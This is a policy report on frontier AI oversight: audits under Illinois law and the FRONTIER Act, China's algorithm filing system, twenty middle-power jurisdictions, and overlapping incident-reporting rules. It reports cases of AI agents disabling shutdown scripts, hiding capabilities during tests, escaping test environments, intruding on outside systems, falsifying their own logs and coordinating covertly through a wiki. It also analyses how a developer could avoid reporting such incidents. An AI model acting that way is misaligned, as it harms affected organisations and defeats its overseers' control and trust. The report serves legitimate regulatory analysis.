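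Under the June federal draft, auditors should have caught the weakness, because they would have had to judge the safeguards as well as the paperwork. Under the FRONTIER Act, the outcome would depend on the company's size. With $2 billion in revenue and $6 billion in AI spending over three years, it would get only the compliance audit, and would pass. As a partial remedy, the under secretary would also set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework and could rule out thresholds like this one.

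Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the Illinois bill, acknowledged this gap when the governor signed it. He told WTOP that a company can do everything in its plan and have an evaluator confirm it, and the model can still be risky to release. But he called the law "a huge step forward". That seems fair as long as nobody mistakes the auditor's report for a safety certificate, which is a real danger when a company can post the summary on its website.

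### Subjective judgements

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed the audit clause. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told an Illinois committee in May 2026 that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications to guide them.

She was partly right. An Illinois auditor has to decide what counts as substantial compliance and whether a safety chief has enough authority, and reasonable auditors could disagree about both. But most of the work is factual, such as checking whether the company published its revised framework within 30 days. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to pay for these audits, supported the bill, and it passed the Illinois House unanimously.

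The objection has more force against the FRONTIER Act's assessments of adequacy. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. Suppose two assessors agree that a model's medical research will save one life a year, and that the worst plausible attack using it would kill 10,000 people. If the first assessor puts the yearly chance of such an attack at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 10 lives a year and the model fails. If the second puts it at 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 0.1 lives and the model passes. Nobody has the data to determine which estimate is right.

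Auditors can avoid subjective judgements by checking only whether a company kept its promises, but then they will approve the 80% threshold. The FRONTIER Act would instead allow these judgements but constrain them. Applicants for a licence would have to submit their methods in advance, the under secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, and officials could order a second assessment to check the first. These measures would reduce, but not end, the disagreement between the two assessors.

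The best reply to TechNet is that without an outside assessor, the company still decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, with no more data than the assessor would have and a large financial interest in the answer.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required third-party audits of hiring software since July 2023, although DLA Piper describes the Illinois Act as the only American AI law with such a requirement. The city's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to have an independent auditor check the tool for race and gender bias every year, and to publish the results.

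Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for these audits. They found audit reports from 18, or about 5%. Only 13 employers had posted the notice that the law requires for job applicants.

The law applies only to tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. A missing report could therefore mean that an employer had broken the law, had decided that it didn't apply, or had no such tool. Nearly all the published audits showed selection rates for the disadvantaged group above 80% of those for the favoured group, a common rule of thumb for fair hiring. Employers may have been using fair tools, but those with worse results could also have concluded that they were exempt.

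Frontier developers have less room for this. Whether the Illinois law covers them depends on their computing power and revenue, and the state must publish a list of the large developers that have filed their disclosure statements. A journalist could quickly find out whether a company on the list has no audit report on its website. The state would still have trouble identifying a developer that did not disclose training a model above 10^26 operations. The New York study also provides little evidence about how good frontier audits will be, because it measured whether reports existed, not how carefully the auditors had worked.

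### Who the auditors are and whom they answer to

Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer can replace its auditor every year. An auditor that earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for another five years has $10 million at stake. If a critical report raised the chance of losing that work by 30 percentage points, the auditor would lose an expected $3 million by writing it, even if the developer never offered or threatened anything.

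The accord has no published rules on independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it leaves open who is qualified to do the assessments and how they should handle conflicts of interest. For example, a firm could help design a company's safety controls and then give a favourable opinion on them. Desai runs an audit firm that sells such assessments, and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. The example is still a good one, and even the Illinois ban on financial interests might not cover a consulting job that had already ended.

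The FRONTIER Act would give auditors of the largest companies a reason to be strict. An auditor would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the failure and recommended a sufficient remedy. But people harmed by a model could hardly ever sue the auditor, because they would need clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. Auditors' strictness would therefore depend mostly on the threat of losing their licence, and an official might hesitate to revoke one if only two or three other organisations were licensed.

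That could easily happen, and legislators seem to expect a shortage of assessors. The FRONTIER Act's assessments would not start until a year after the first licensed organisation had the capacity to take on a client. The bill would also require yearly reports to Congress on how many assessors there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the AI industry. The EU's code excuses companies that can't find an evaluator. A 2026 Virginia law directs officials to study whether licensing assessors is feasible.

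Auditing is difficult partly because it takes two kinds of expertise. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither background is enough alone. Illinois lets an audit firm qualify if it has experience hiring or contracting technical experts. This should increase the number of qualified firms, but the same few experts may end up working for several of them.

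### Whether the first auditors will set the standard

The accord's auditors should be in place by the end of 2026, a year before the first Illinois audits. Illinois auditors will have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but no comparable set exists for catastrophic risks from AI. An auditor starting work in Illinois in 2028 will therefore probably look at what the accord's auditors did in 2027. The signatories could also end up writing part of the benchmark for their own audits through their regular meetings on safety standards.

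Others would then depend on the early practice. National Law Review advises businesses that buy AI services to ask for audit summaries in their contracts. Once many contracts refer to a particular kind of report, changing it becomes a nuisance for customers as well as auditors. The government may also build on the early practice. In October, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the administration's AI task force, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance and enforce the rules, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

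Desai reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and a certification company called AIUC have already combined SOC 2 examinations, a common type of data-security audit, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This is conversion, since accountants designed SOC 2 for other purposes. If the accord's auditors take the same approach, frontier audits will at first be good at checking a company's controls but poor at judging whether its thresholds make sense.

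So far, though, legislators have taken their wording from earlier bills, not from auditors' practice. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a yearly compliance audit. According to the California Legislature's summary, developers would have had to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model was available plus five years. The Illinois statute and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, have nearly the same rule, including the five-year period, so text from SB 1047 was probably reused in the Illinois statute and then in the federal bill.

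Lawmakers who copied earlier text were not bound to keep its substance. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general read the unredacted report, and Illinois dropped that provision. New York repealed its audit duty, which is displacement, while the Illinois and White House audits are new layers. The federal bills add an assessment of adequacy that Illinois doesn't have. So far, the evidence shows that the laws resemble each other, and it is too early to say whether audit practice will bind later laws.

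If the same firms use the same templates in 2027 and 2028, that would be weak evidence of path dependence, because those templates might be the best ones. It would be much stronger evidence if a legislature or agency wanted assessments of adequacy but settled for controls audits because auditors had trained for nothing else. If regulators imposed a new method and the audit firms adopted it within a year at modest cost, that would be evidence against path dependence. Outsiders may struggle to make the comparison if the first auditors' findings stay private.

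## China and twenty middle powers: new duties for existing institutions

Governments tend to handle new problems with the people and tools they already have. China has regulated AI mainly through its internet regulator, and most other governments have given the work to ministries, financial supervisors and privacy authorities. Because governments rely on existing institutions, early choices can bind later ones even when nobody copies a law.

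### One filing system for four sets of rules

China's algorithm register began with its rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what people see in a news feed or a shopping app. Since March 2022, a company whose service can sway public opinion or mobilise people has had to file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. It must also carry out a security assessment. Regulators had used the same test of who must comply since 2018 to decide which forums, chat groups and live-streaming services needed assessing.

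Later rules sent companies back to this system instead of creating a new one.

| Rules on | In force | What they reused |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | The 2018 test and security assessment |
| Synthetic media, such as cloned voices and faces | January 2023 | Filing and assessment; companies that supply the technology must file too |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Filing and assessment |
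| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2025 | Companies hand in their labelling materials when they file |

Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a law firm's review, treats the first three as the basic framework for AI compliance in China. Each new set of rules left the earlier ones in force, which is layering. The CAC changed its filing system more. The system began as a register of news-feed algorithms, and companies notified the regulator after launch. By 2023, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), providers of public generative AI had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. This made filing close to a licensing requirement for chatbots.

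The CAC's role grew with each step. In 2025 it ran a national campaign against AI misuse, whose targets included unregistered models. By June, platforms working under Shanghai's cyberspace office had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents, Mondaq reports. Penalties across the country mostly concerned content and missing filings. In late 2025 the CAC also published draft rules on AI services that imitate people, according to People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*.

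Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, a commentary from July 2026, credits China's earlier regulation of social media, gaming and e-commerce with giving it tools that suit a fast-moving technology. Those tools did let the CAC act quickly, but whether a company must file still depends on its service's influence over the public. A modest chatbot with a million users therefore has to register, while a model that could help someone design a pathogen may not have to if the company offers it only to a few laboratories.

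### What Chinese developers must do about frontier risk

To pass the security assessment, a provider has to show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable. A recommended national standard from 2025 breaks this down into 31 categories of risk. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security, and do much less to prevent catastrophes.

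Some newer measures come closer. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has general provisions on monitoring and assessing AI risks. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. It requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety.

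The most direct language on frontier risk is in guidance. Since 2024, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a yearly AI safety framework under the CAC's direction. A longer version of the same article, in The Straits Times, traces how the framework's wording developed. In the 2024 edition, the committee said nobody could rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself and sought power. In the 2025 edition, it added a principle of preventing loss of control. By September 2026, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) described reported cases in which one model disabled a shutdown script to keep working, another hid what it could do when it detected a test, and others broke out of a test environment into real systems.

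The framework doesn't bind anyone. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), compared it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. It may also be an early draft of law. TC260 published a guide to labelling AI-generated content in August 2023, and the CAC issued binding labelling measures 19 months later.

Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also pledged in December 2024 to assess their models' safety before release, and five more signed an updated version in 2025. But no national rule requires a Chinese developer to test whether its models could help with biological weapons, or to write a safety framework like those California enforces. Zhang and colleagues recommend making both mandatory.

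### The law that China has promised

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the economic planning agency, announced that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. The government will also write rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and draw up safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of an AI system, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

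SBS News' *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* adds that the government would review the rules regularly and revise outdated ones, and that companies should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that companies would get transition periods and guidance on compliance.

For frontier developers, the life-cycle standards could matter most because they could cover training and internal testing, stages during which models have escaped. The current assessment happens just before release. The new standards would add to the nearly 200 that China already has, according to the industry ministry's count in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

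So far, though, this is a promise. The justice minister had made a similar one at the annual parliamentary session. A vice minister repeated it in May (Global Times, *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*, 2026), and the planning agency repeated it in July (Tang, *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1*, 2026). Meanwhile, existing bodies keep adding their own rules. On 26 November the National Data Administration opened a ten-day consultation on data rules for AI (Kangxin, *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集*, 2026).

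As reported, the November announcement did not name any rule for repeal. The July commentary on Mondaq urged legislators to improve algorithm registration and security assessment and, when appropriate, move them from agency rules into higher-level law. That would replace the filing system's legal basis but strengthen the system.

Path dependence is plausible for the filing system, because the drafters of later rules referred companies to it by name instead of building another. It is less plausible for the focus on content, because a government this worried about public opinion would probably have required companies to register chatbots in 2023 even if it had never regulated news feeds. Nobody has tried to abandon the filing system, so the difficulty of doing so is unknown.

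### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

China has frontier developers to regulate, but most governments have to deal with models that foreign companies build. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what some of them have done. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has influence over how companies deploy AI but hosts no frontier developer. Its test for a frontier developer is California's training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. France and Canada qualify as middle powers because Mistral's and Cohere's models are estimated to fall below that threshold.

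The sample consists of the EU and 19 other middle powers: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The researchers considered both regional spread and which languages they could read. They warn against generalising from the sample, which isn't random.

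Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions in four areas:

- assessing systemic risks;
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them;
- prohibiting uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches; and
- reporting serious incidents.

The researchers worked only from primary texts, and when a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction. The researchers left out defence, national security and companies' voluntary pledges. They found 101 instruments containing 382 relevant provisions, of which 85 (22%) are binding law.

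However, a rule can have more force than its legal form suggests. The sample includes no binding law from Japan, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

### Old bodies can enforce, new ones can test

The instruments name 144 bodies with some role in governing AI.

| Kind of body | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Created for AI | 31 | 22% |
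| Older, with a formal AI mandate added later | 84 | 58% |
| Older, with work that reaches AI but no formal mandate | 29 | 20% |

Schwab and colleagues describe close to four in five of the institutions as older than the AI mandate they now exercise. Strictly, that is true only of the 84 that have a formal AI mandate, since the other 29 have none. Giving an old body a formal AI mandate is conversion, so the share of institutions in that group of 84, 58%, is the better measure of how common conversion is.

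Only nine of the 144 bodies are dedicated AI regulators, and five of those, in the UK, Canada, Germany, India and Australia, are safety institutes that can't enforce anything. Of all 31 bodies created for AI, only four have enforcement powers: the EU AI Office, two Emirati bodies and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill. Across the whole sample, 48% of bodies have such powers, which implies that about 65 of the 113 older bodies (58%) have them, compared with 13% of the new ones.

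The same gap appears in the rules on evaluation. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing models or checking claims about them. Only six are binding, and 90 allow or require a company or agency to assess itself. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The rest are in much the same position as the renamed US testing institute, which works with companies by agreement.

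By contrast, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can keep a chatbot off the market, but an official at one of its technical centres, quoted in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), said that China still lacked regular specialist testing of models' safety guardrails.

### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's general AI statute, the Framework Act, has been in force since January 2026. Apart from the EU, South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the sample that has used such a law to place binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. Some of these duties apply only to models that exceed 10^26 operations, are state of the art, and meet a test of severity. Schwab and colleagues used the same compute figure to choose their sample, so no Korean company had crossed it on their estimates. For now, those duties can therefore apply only to foreign developers.

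The statute also covers AI in ten sensitive fields, such as hiring and medicine. Companies can ask the science ministry, an existing body, whether their systems are covered, but it had received only about ten requests, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. This means either that few companies are unsure whether their systems are covered or that few are paying attention.

The study leaves unclear whether South Korea's Framework Act requires developers to have their models evaluated. Schwab and colleagues list one of its articles as a binding evaluation duty that reaches developers, but their abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has one. South Korea also has a safety institute, but it has no enforcement powers. The researchers found a duty to report serious AI incidents in the financial supervisor's voluntary guidelines for banks and similar firms, not in the Framework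 Act, so the country still relies on existing regulators despite its new statute.

The UK has no general AI statute. It has 16 instruments with 44 relevant provisions, more provisions than any jurisdiction outside the EU except Australia. Twelve of these provisions are binding. They are in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none applies to the developer of a general-purpose model as such. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but only models that companies choose to submit.

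In ten test runs in July 2026, the institute recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people. It could publish these cases, but it had no power to make the developer change the model. The regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act can fine companies, but Parliament gave it that power to deal with online platforms.

### What a borrowed regulator is good for

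Financial supervisors show the advantages best. Schwab and colleagues found five AI instruments for the financial sector. None is a statute, but together they contain 15 of the sample's 55 recommendations from bodies with enforcement powers. A central bank already has a list of the firms it supervises, staff who talk to them and the power to withdraw their licences. When the Central Bank of the UAE issued guidance on AI in 2026, banks had good reason to follow it without waiting for a law. Something similar happened in Chile, where the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but according to a Chilean expert, chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as chatbots.

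Existing mandates also limit what these institutions can do. A central bank can question a bank about the model it uses, but it usually has no authority over the company that trained the model. If an AI agent at a bank copied itself to an outside server without moving money or leaking data, rules on fraud and data breaches might not apply. Of the 97 provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in sector-specific instruments, four concern evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and no regulator can enforce them.

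Governments can adapt existing tools to AI. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority told the firms it supervises to report suspicions that arise from generative AI or deepfakes, so its existing reporting channel now covers some AI cases. This approach works when AI offers a new way to commit an existing offence, but it works less well for loss of control over AI systems, which no financial regulator has had to supervise.

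Middle powers may also have chosen deliberately to regulate the use of AI. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks that countries without frontier developers have little hope of constraining the companies that build frontier models and should concentrate on how people deploy AI. By that standard, most of these governments are acting sensibly. But focusing on use leaves them dependent on the US, China and the EU for protection against models that are dangerous before deployment.

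Giving the institutes enforcement powers could close the gap in enforcement, but companies now submit models voluntarily, and some might stop if a bad result could lead to a fine. A government could avoid this by making testing compulsory, or by letting the institute keep testing while an existing regulator acts on its reports. The second option looks easier for most middle powers because it needs no new enforcement agency, but the regulator would still need authority over the developer.

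### What one date can show

Schwab and colleagues offer the link between borrowed institutions and weak duties on developers as a hypothesis for further research. Their count from 30 July 2026 fits with path dependence but can't establish it, because it doesn't record which other bodies a government considered or what it would have cost to set one up.

The figure of four in five also has a more ordinary explanation. General-purpose AI is a few years old and most ministries are decades old, so almost any theory would predict that most bodies dealing with the technology are older than it is. To learn much from the figure, we would need to compare it with a baseline, such as the share of older bodies among those that handled data protection law in its first years. Governments without frontier developers also had a reason to regulate deployment, whatever institutions they started with.

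Even a complete history might not show whether early choices influenced later ones. In the Pólya urn from the start of this report, three reds followed by a black have a probability of 1/20. The same sequence could come from a coin with one red side and one black, whose chance of landing on red, *p*, is fixed beforehand at a random value between 0 and 1. Its probability is then the average of *p*³(1 − *p*), which is 1/4 − 1/5, or 1/20 again. Every sequence is as likely with the coin as with the urn, but earlier results influence later ones only in the urn. Similarly, a country may keep choosing its old regulators because each choice makes the next more likely, as in the urn, or because it preferred them from the beginning, as with the coin.

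Evidence about how governments decided could distinguish these explanations. A cabinet paper showing that a government rejected a new AI agency because its telecoms regulator already had the staff would support path dependence. The UAE's decision in June 2026 to create a new AI authority with enforcement powers counts against any strong form of path dependence, at least there. Schwab and colleagues publish dated versions of their database, so in a few years someone could check which bodies received the next round of duties and ask officials why they chose them.

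## One incident under several reporting rules

When a frontier model does something dangerous, several reporting rules can apply to the same event. The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report certain incidents, but they differ on what counts as an incident, how soon the report is due and who receives it. These laws deal poorly with incidents in which AI agents get into other organisations' computer systems without physically hurting anyone, as happened several times in 2026.

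### What developers must report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, quotes the Act's definition. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
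- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Companies have five days to report such a breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Fortune (2026) attributes a two-day limit for the most severe incidents to Article 55. But Article 55 requires only a report "without undue delay", so the two-day limit presumably comes from the code too.

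The three American laws all use the term "critical safety incident" and define it in the same four ways:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the laws define it, materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

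| | EU AI Act and code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | **Not yet:** 1 January 2027 | **Not yet:** 1 January 2027 |
| What starts the clock | Not fixed in the Act | Discovering the incident | Determining that one has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
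| Usual deadline | "Without undue delay"; five or 15 days for most incidents under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate rule in the Act | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
| Who receives the usual report | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
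| Confidentiality | Regulators may share information with American counterparts | Exempt from public records law; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | The same, from 2028 | The same, from 2029 |

The California entries follow the statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). For Illinois, National Law Review says incident reporting starts in 2028. However, the text from the Illinois General Assembly sets that year for the safety framework and the audit, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, lists the Act as in force from 1 January 2027.

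SB 53 has a second, broader definition of the same term in its whistleblower section. Under that definition, a theft of weights counts even if it damages only property, and the model doesn't have to be a frontier model. The definition helps decide which employees the law protects, but it doesn't add to what the company must report.

### An intrusion with no injuries

Suppose that in early 2027, when all four sets of rules apply, a large developer is testing an unreleased model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer has signed the EU's code. During the test, the model gains unauthorised access to an outside company's server and reads some files. Nobody is hurt, and the developer learns of the access at hour 0.

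No report is due in any of the three states. The developer has clearly lost control of the model, but loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The server held no model weights, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the model didn't deceive its developer. The states might still learn of the intrusion from the developer's next quarterly summary of risks from internal use. But as LawAI points out about California, the developer has to summarise only the assessments it chooses to make.

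In the EU, the developer has to decide whether the intrusion is a serious incident and whether the rules cover the model at all. The intrusion probably isn't a serious incident under the Act's own definition, because "property" there seems to mean physical objects, according to LawAI. Under the code, however, a serious cybersecurity breach would be reportable by hour 120. The rules might not cover the model, since the Act mainly applies to models on the EU market. A cautious company would report anyway, but a company that wanted to stay quiet would have a respectable argument on each point.

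### The same intrusion with lives at risk

A second case is the same except that the server runs hospital equipment, which the intrusion has made unreliable. Nobody has been hurt yet, but a patient could die within hours.

Read literally, the states' 24-hour rule doesn't apply here, although this looks like the kind of case they wrote it for. The rule covers a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk of death, and a loss of control becomes a critical safety incident only after it has killed or injured someone. If a patient were injured at hour 30 and others were still in danger, the developer would have until hour 54 to alert an authority. Its reports to New York and Illinois would be due at hour 102 and its report to California at hour 390.

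A court might well reject this reading, because a rule about imminent danger is of little use if it applies only after someone has been injured. Any sensible developer would also call the hospital at once. But a developer that didn't call would have a decent defence against a fine under these laws.

In the EU, the code's five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach would still apply unless the hospital's systems were seriously and irreversibly disrupted. "Without undue delay" should mean much less than five days when patients are in danger.

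Deception is the only one of the states' four categories that doesn't require harm first. Suppose the model also falsified its activity log to hide the intrusion, and the developer immediately recognised this as a sign of materially increased catastrophic risk. The table shows which reports would be due with and without the deception.

| Due by | Access only | Access and lives at risk | Access and deception | Access, deception and lives at risk |
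|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Nothing | Nothing, read literally | Nothing | A suitable authority |
| 72 hours | Nothing | Nothing, read literally | New York and Illinois | New York and Illinois |
| 5 days | AI Office, if the rules cover the model | The same | The same | The same |
| 15 days | Nothing | Nothing, read literally | California | California |

In practice, the developer would need time to recognise the deception. Suppose its investigators find the false log at hour 40, but its managers don't conclude that catastrophic risk has increased until hour 200. If the log alone was enough for a reasonable belief, the Illinois report is due at hour 112. California's 15 days arguably start only at hour 200, so the California report would be due at hour 560, almost 19 days after the Illinois report.

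New York's deadline could be either hour 112 or hour 272, because its law allows 72 hours from a determination "or" from learning enough facts and doesn't specify that the earlier deadline applies. Illinois avoided this ambiguity by keeping only the second trigger.

### Duplicates and gaps

If the incident involved deception, the developer would have to send much the same information to five offices, two of them in Illinois. This duplication is fairly harmless. The states require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain" description, so one page would be enough for all of them. A single call to a suitable authority could probably also satisfy the 24-hour rule in all three states.

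Obeying one of these rules never means breaking another, but reporting early can make it harder to report precisely. New York and Illinois want a report while the investigation is still going on. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission expects companies to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take, and The Next Web notes that it can fine them for supplying incomplete information. A company could send a short first report and add to it later, which all three state laws allow.

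The gaps are more serious. The state rules miss most intrusions that don't injure anyone, and they apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI points out that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model mainly responsible for July's attack on Hugging Face was above that threshold. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models but don't require it.

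The reporting sections also don't require anyone to tell the outside company that a model has accessed its server. California can share reports with its own agencies and the federal government, but not with other developers that might have the same weakness. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may fill some of this gap.

### Reading the EU definition by its purpose

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. LawAI analyzed whether it had to, and the answer is less obvious than the incident's size suggests. About 1,200 agents were involved, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. Some falsified their own transcripts.

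Taken literally, the definition of a serious incident doesn't cover the attack. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, nothing physical broke, and no sufficiently serious violation of fundamental rights is publicly known. The legislators had written the definition for AI products and didn't adapt it when they added the chapter on models.

LawAI argues for a broader reading in three steps.

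1. The duty exists so that the AI Office learns about systemic risks, and a definition that left out cyberattacks would defeat that purpose. EU courts interpret laws partly by their objectives.
2. The Commission's guidelines already treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. One of their examples is "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The model can therefore be the attacker as well as the target.
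3. A model doesn't have to cause an incident directly. The main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July while the incident was under way. Once a released model brings an incident within the Act, a useful report has to cover the other models too.

The first two steps seem to describe the rule's purpose correctly. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court, and a company facing a fine could reasonably object that it should be able to find its duties in the statute. The third step wouldn't help if every model involved were internal. LawAI would like the Commission to extend reporting to internal models when an incident has a substantial effect in the EU, but isn't sure the Act allows this. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* also calls on the Commission to clarify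 the rules for incidents before release.

### RubyGems and the Australian health portal

In May 2026, someone flooded RubyGems, a registry where programmers share Ruby software, with hundreds of malicious packages. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* reported that the registry's security team had been working on the problem for hours. In September, independent researchers attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. LawAI describes some of the packages as attempts to steal users' credentials.

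OpenAI's account is milder. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI hadn't filed a formal report.

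That isn't enough to show that OpenAI broke the law. Under the Act's literal definition, it probably had nothing to report. The code, which OpenAI has signed, requires it to report serious cybersecurity breaches, but the two sides disagree about what the agents did, and it isn't publicly known whether the models involved were on the EU market. If this was a serious breach and the rules covered the models, OpenAI was late. The researchers published their account on 11 September, and Euractiv wrote a week later that there was still no formal report. More than five days had therefore passed, even if OpenAI first learned of the incident from that account.

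I would therefore call the missing report a matter of legal uncertainty in the EU. In California it looks like a gap in the law's coverage, because SB 53 was in force but nobody was hurt. The case that there was a breach would be much stronger if OpenAI's records showed that the agents had taken credentials and that the company knew.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the EU reporting duty narrowly. It bases this partly on another incident that it says OpenAI didn't report, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. But The Next Web and Fortune say the Commission confirmed receiving a report about the wiki. If they are right, OpenAI reported an incident with no demonstrated damage but not the one that disrupted a software registry, so a narrow reading of the law can't be the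 whole explanation.

Less is publicly known about the other case that LawAI discusses, a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported the breach to the AI Office, but these reports aren't normally public, so its silence doesn't show that it failed to. The Commission may find out anyway, because the questions it sent in November included how many incidents there had been, according to Uuk. SB 53 would have required a report to California only if the breach had led to an injury or involved a kind of deception that the law covers.

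Outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents. Every regime here has the same weakness, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and the state deadlines don't start until it notices. LawAI recommends that California also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that companies gain nothing by not looking. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the AI Office should evaluate models itself rather than rely on companies' reports. cep points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones.

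Stricter duties could make companies more reluctant to look for problems or admit them. LawAI suggests that the AI Office treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and mentions aviation's stronger protection from sanctions as another option. Under the code, reporting an incident already doesn't count as admitting wrongdoing. More leniency seems reasonable for reporting itself, but extending it to whatever caused the incident would be a mistake, because a company could then avoid penalties for poor containment by reporting promptly.

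### One report for several regulators

All three state laws allow a federal report to replace the state one, under certain conditions. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. A developer can then satisfy California's incident rules by declaring that it will follow the federal standard and doing so. If it makes the declaration but doesn't follow the standard, it violates California law. Since guidance can qualify, a voluntary federal standard could become binding on a developer that made this declaration.

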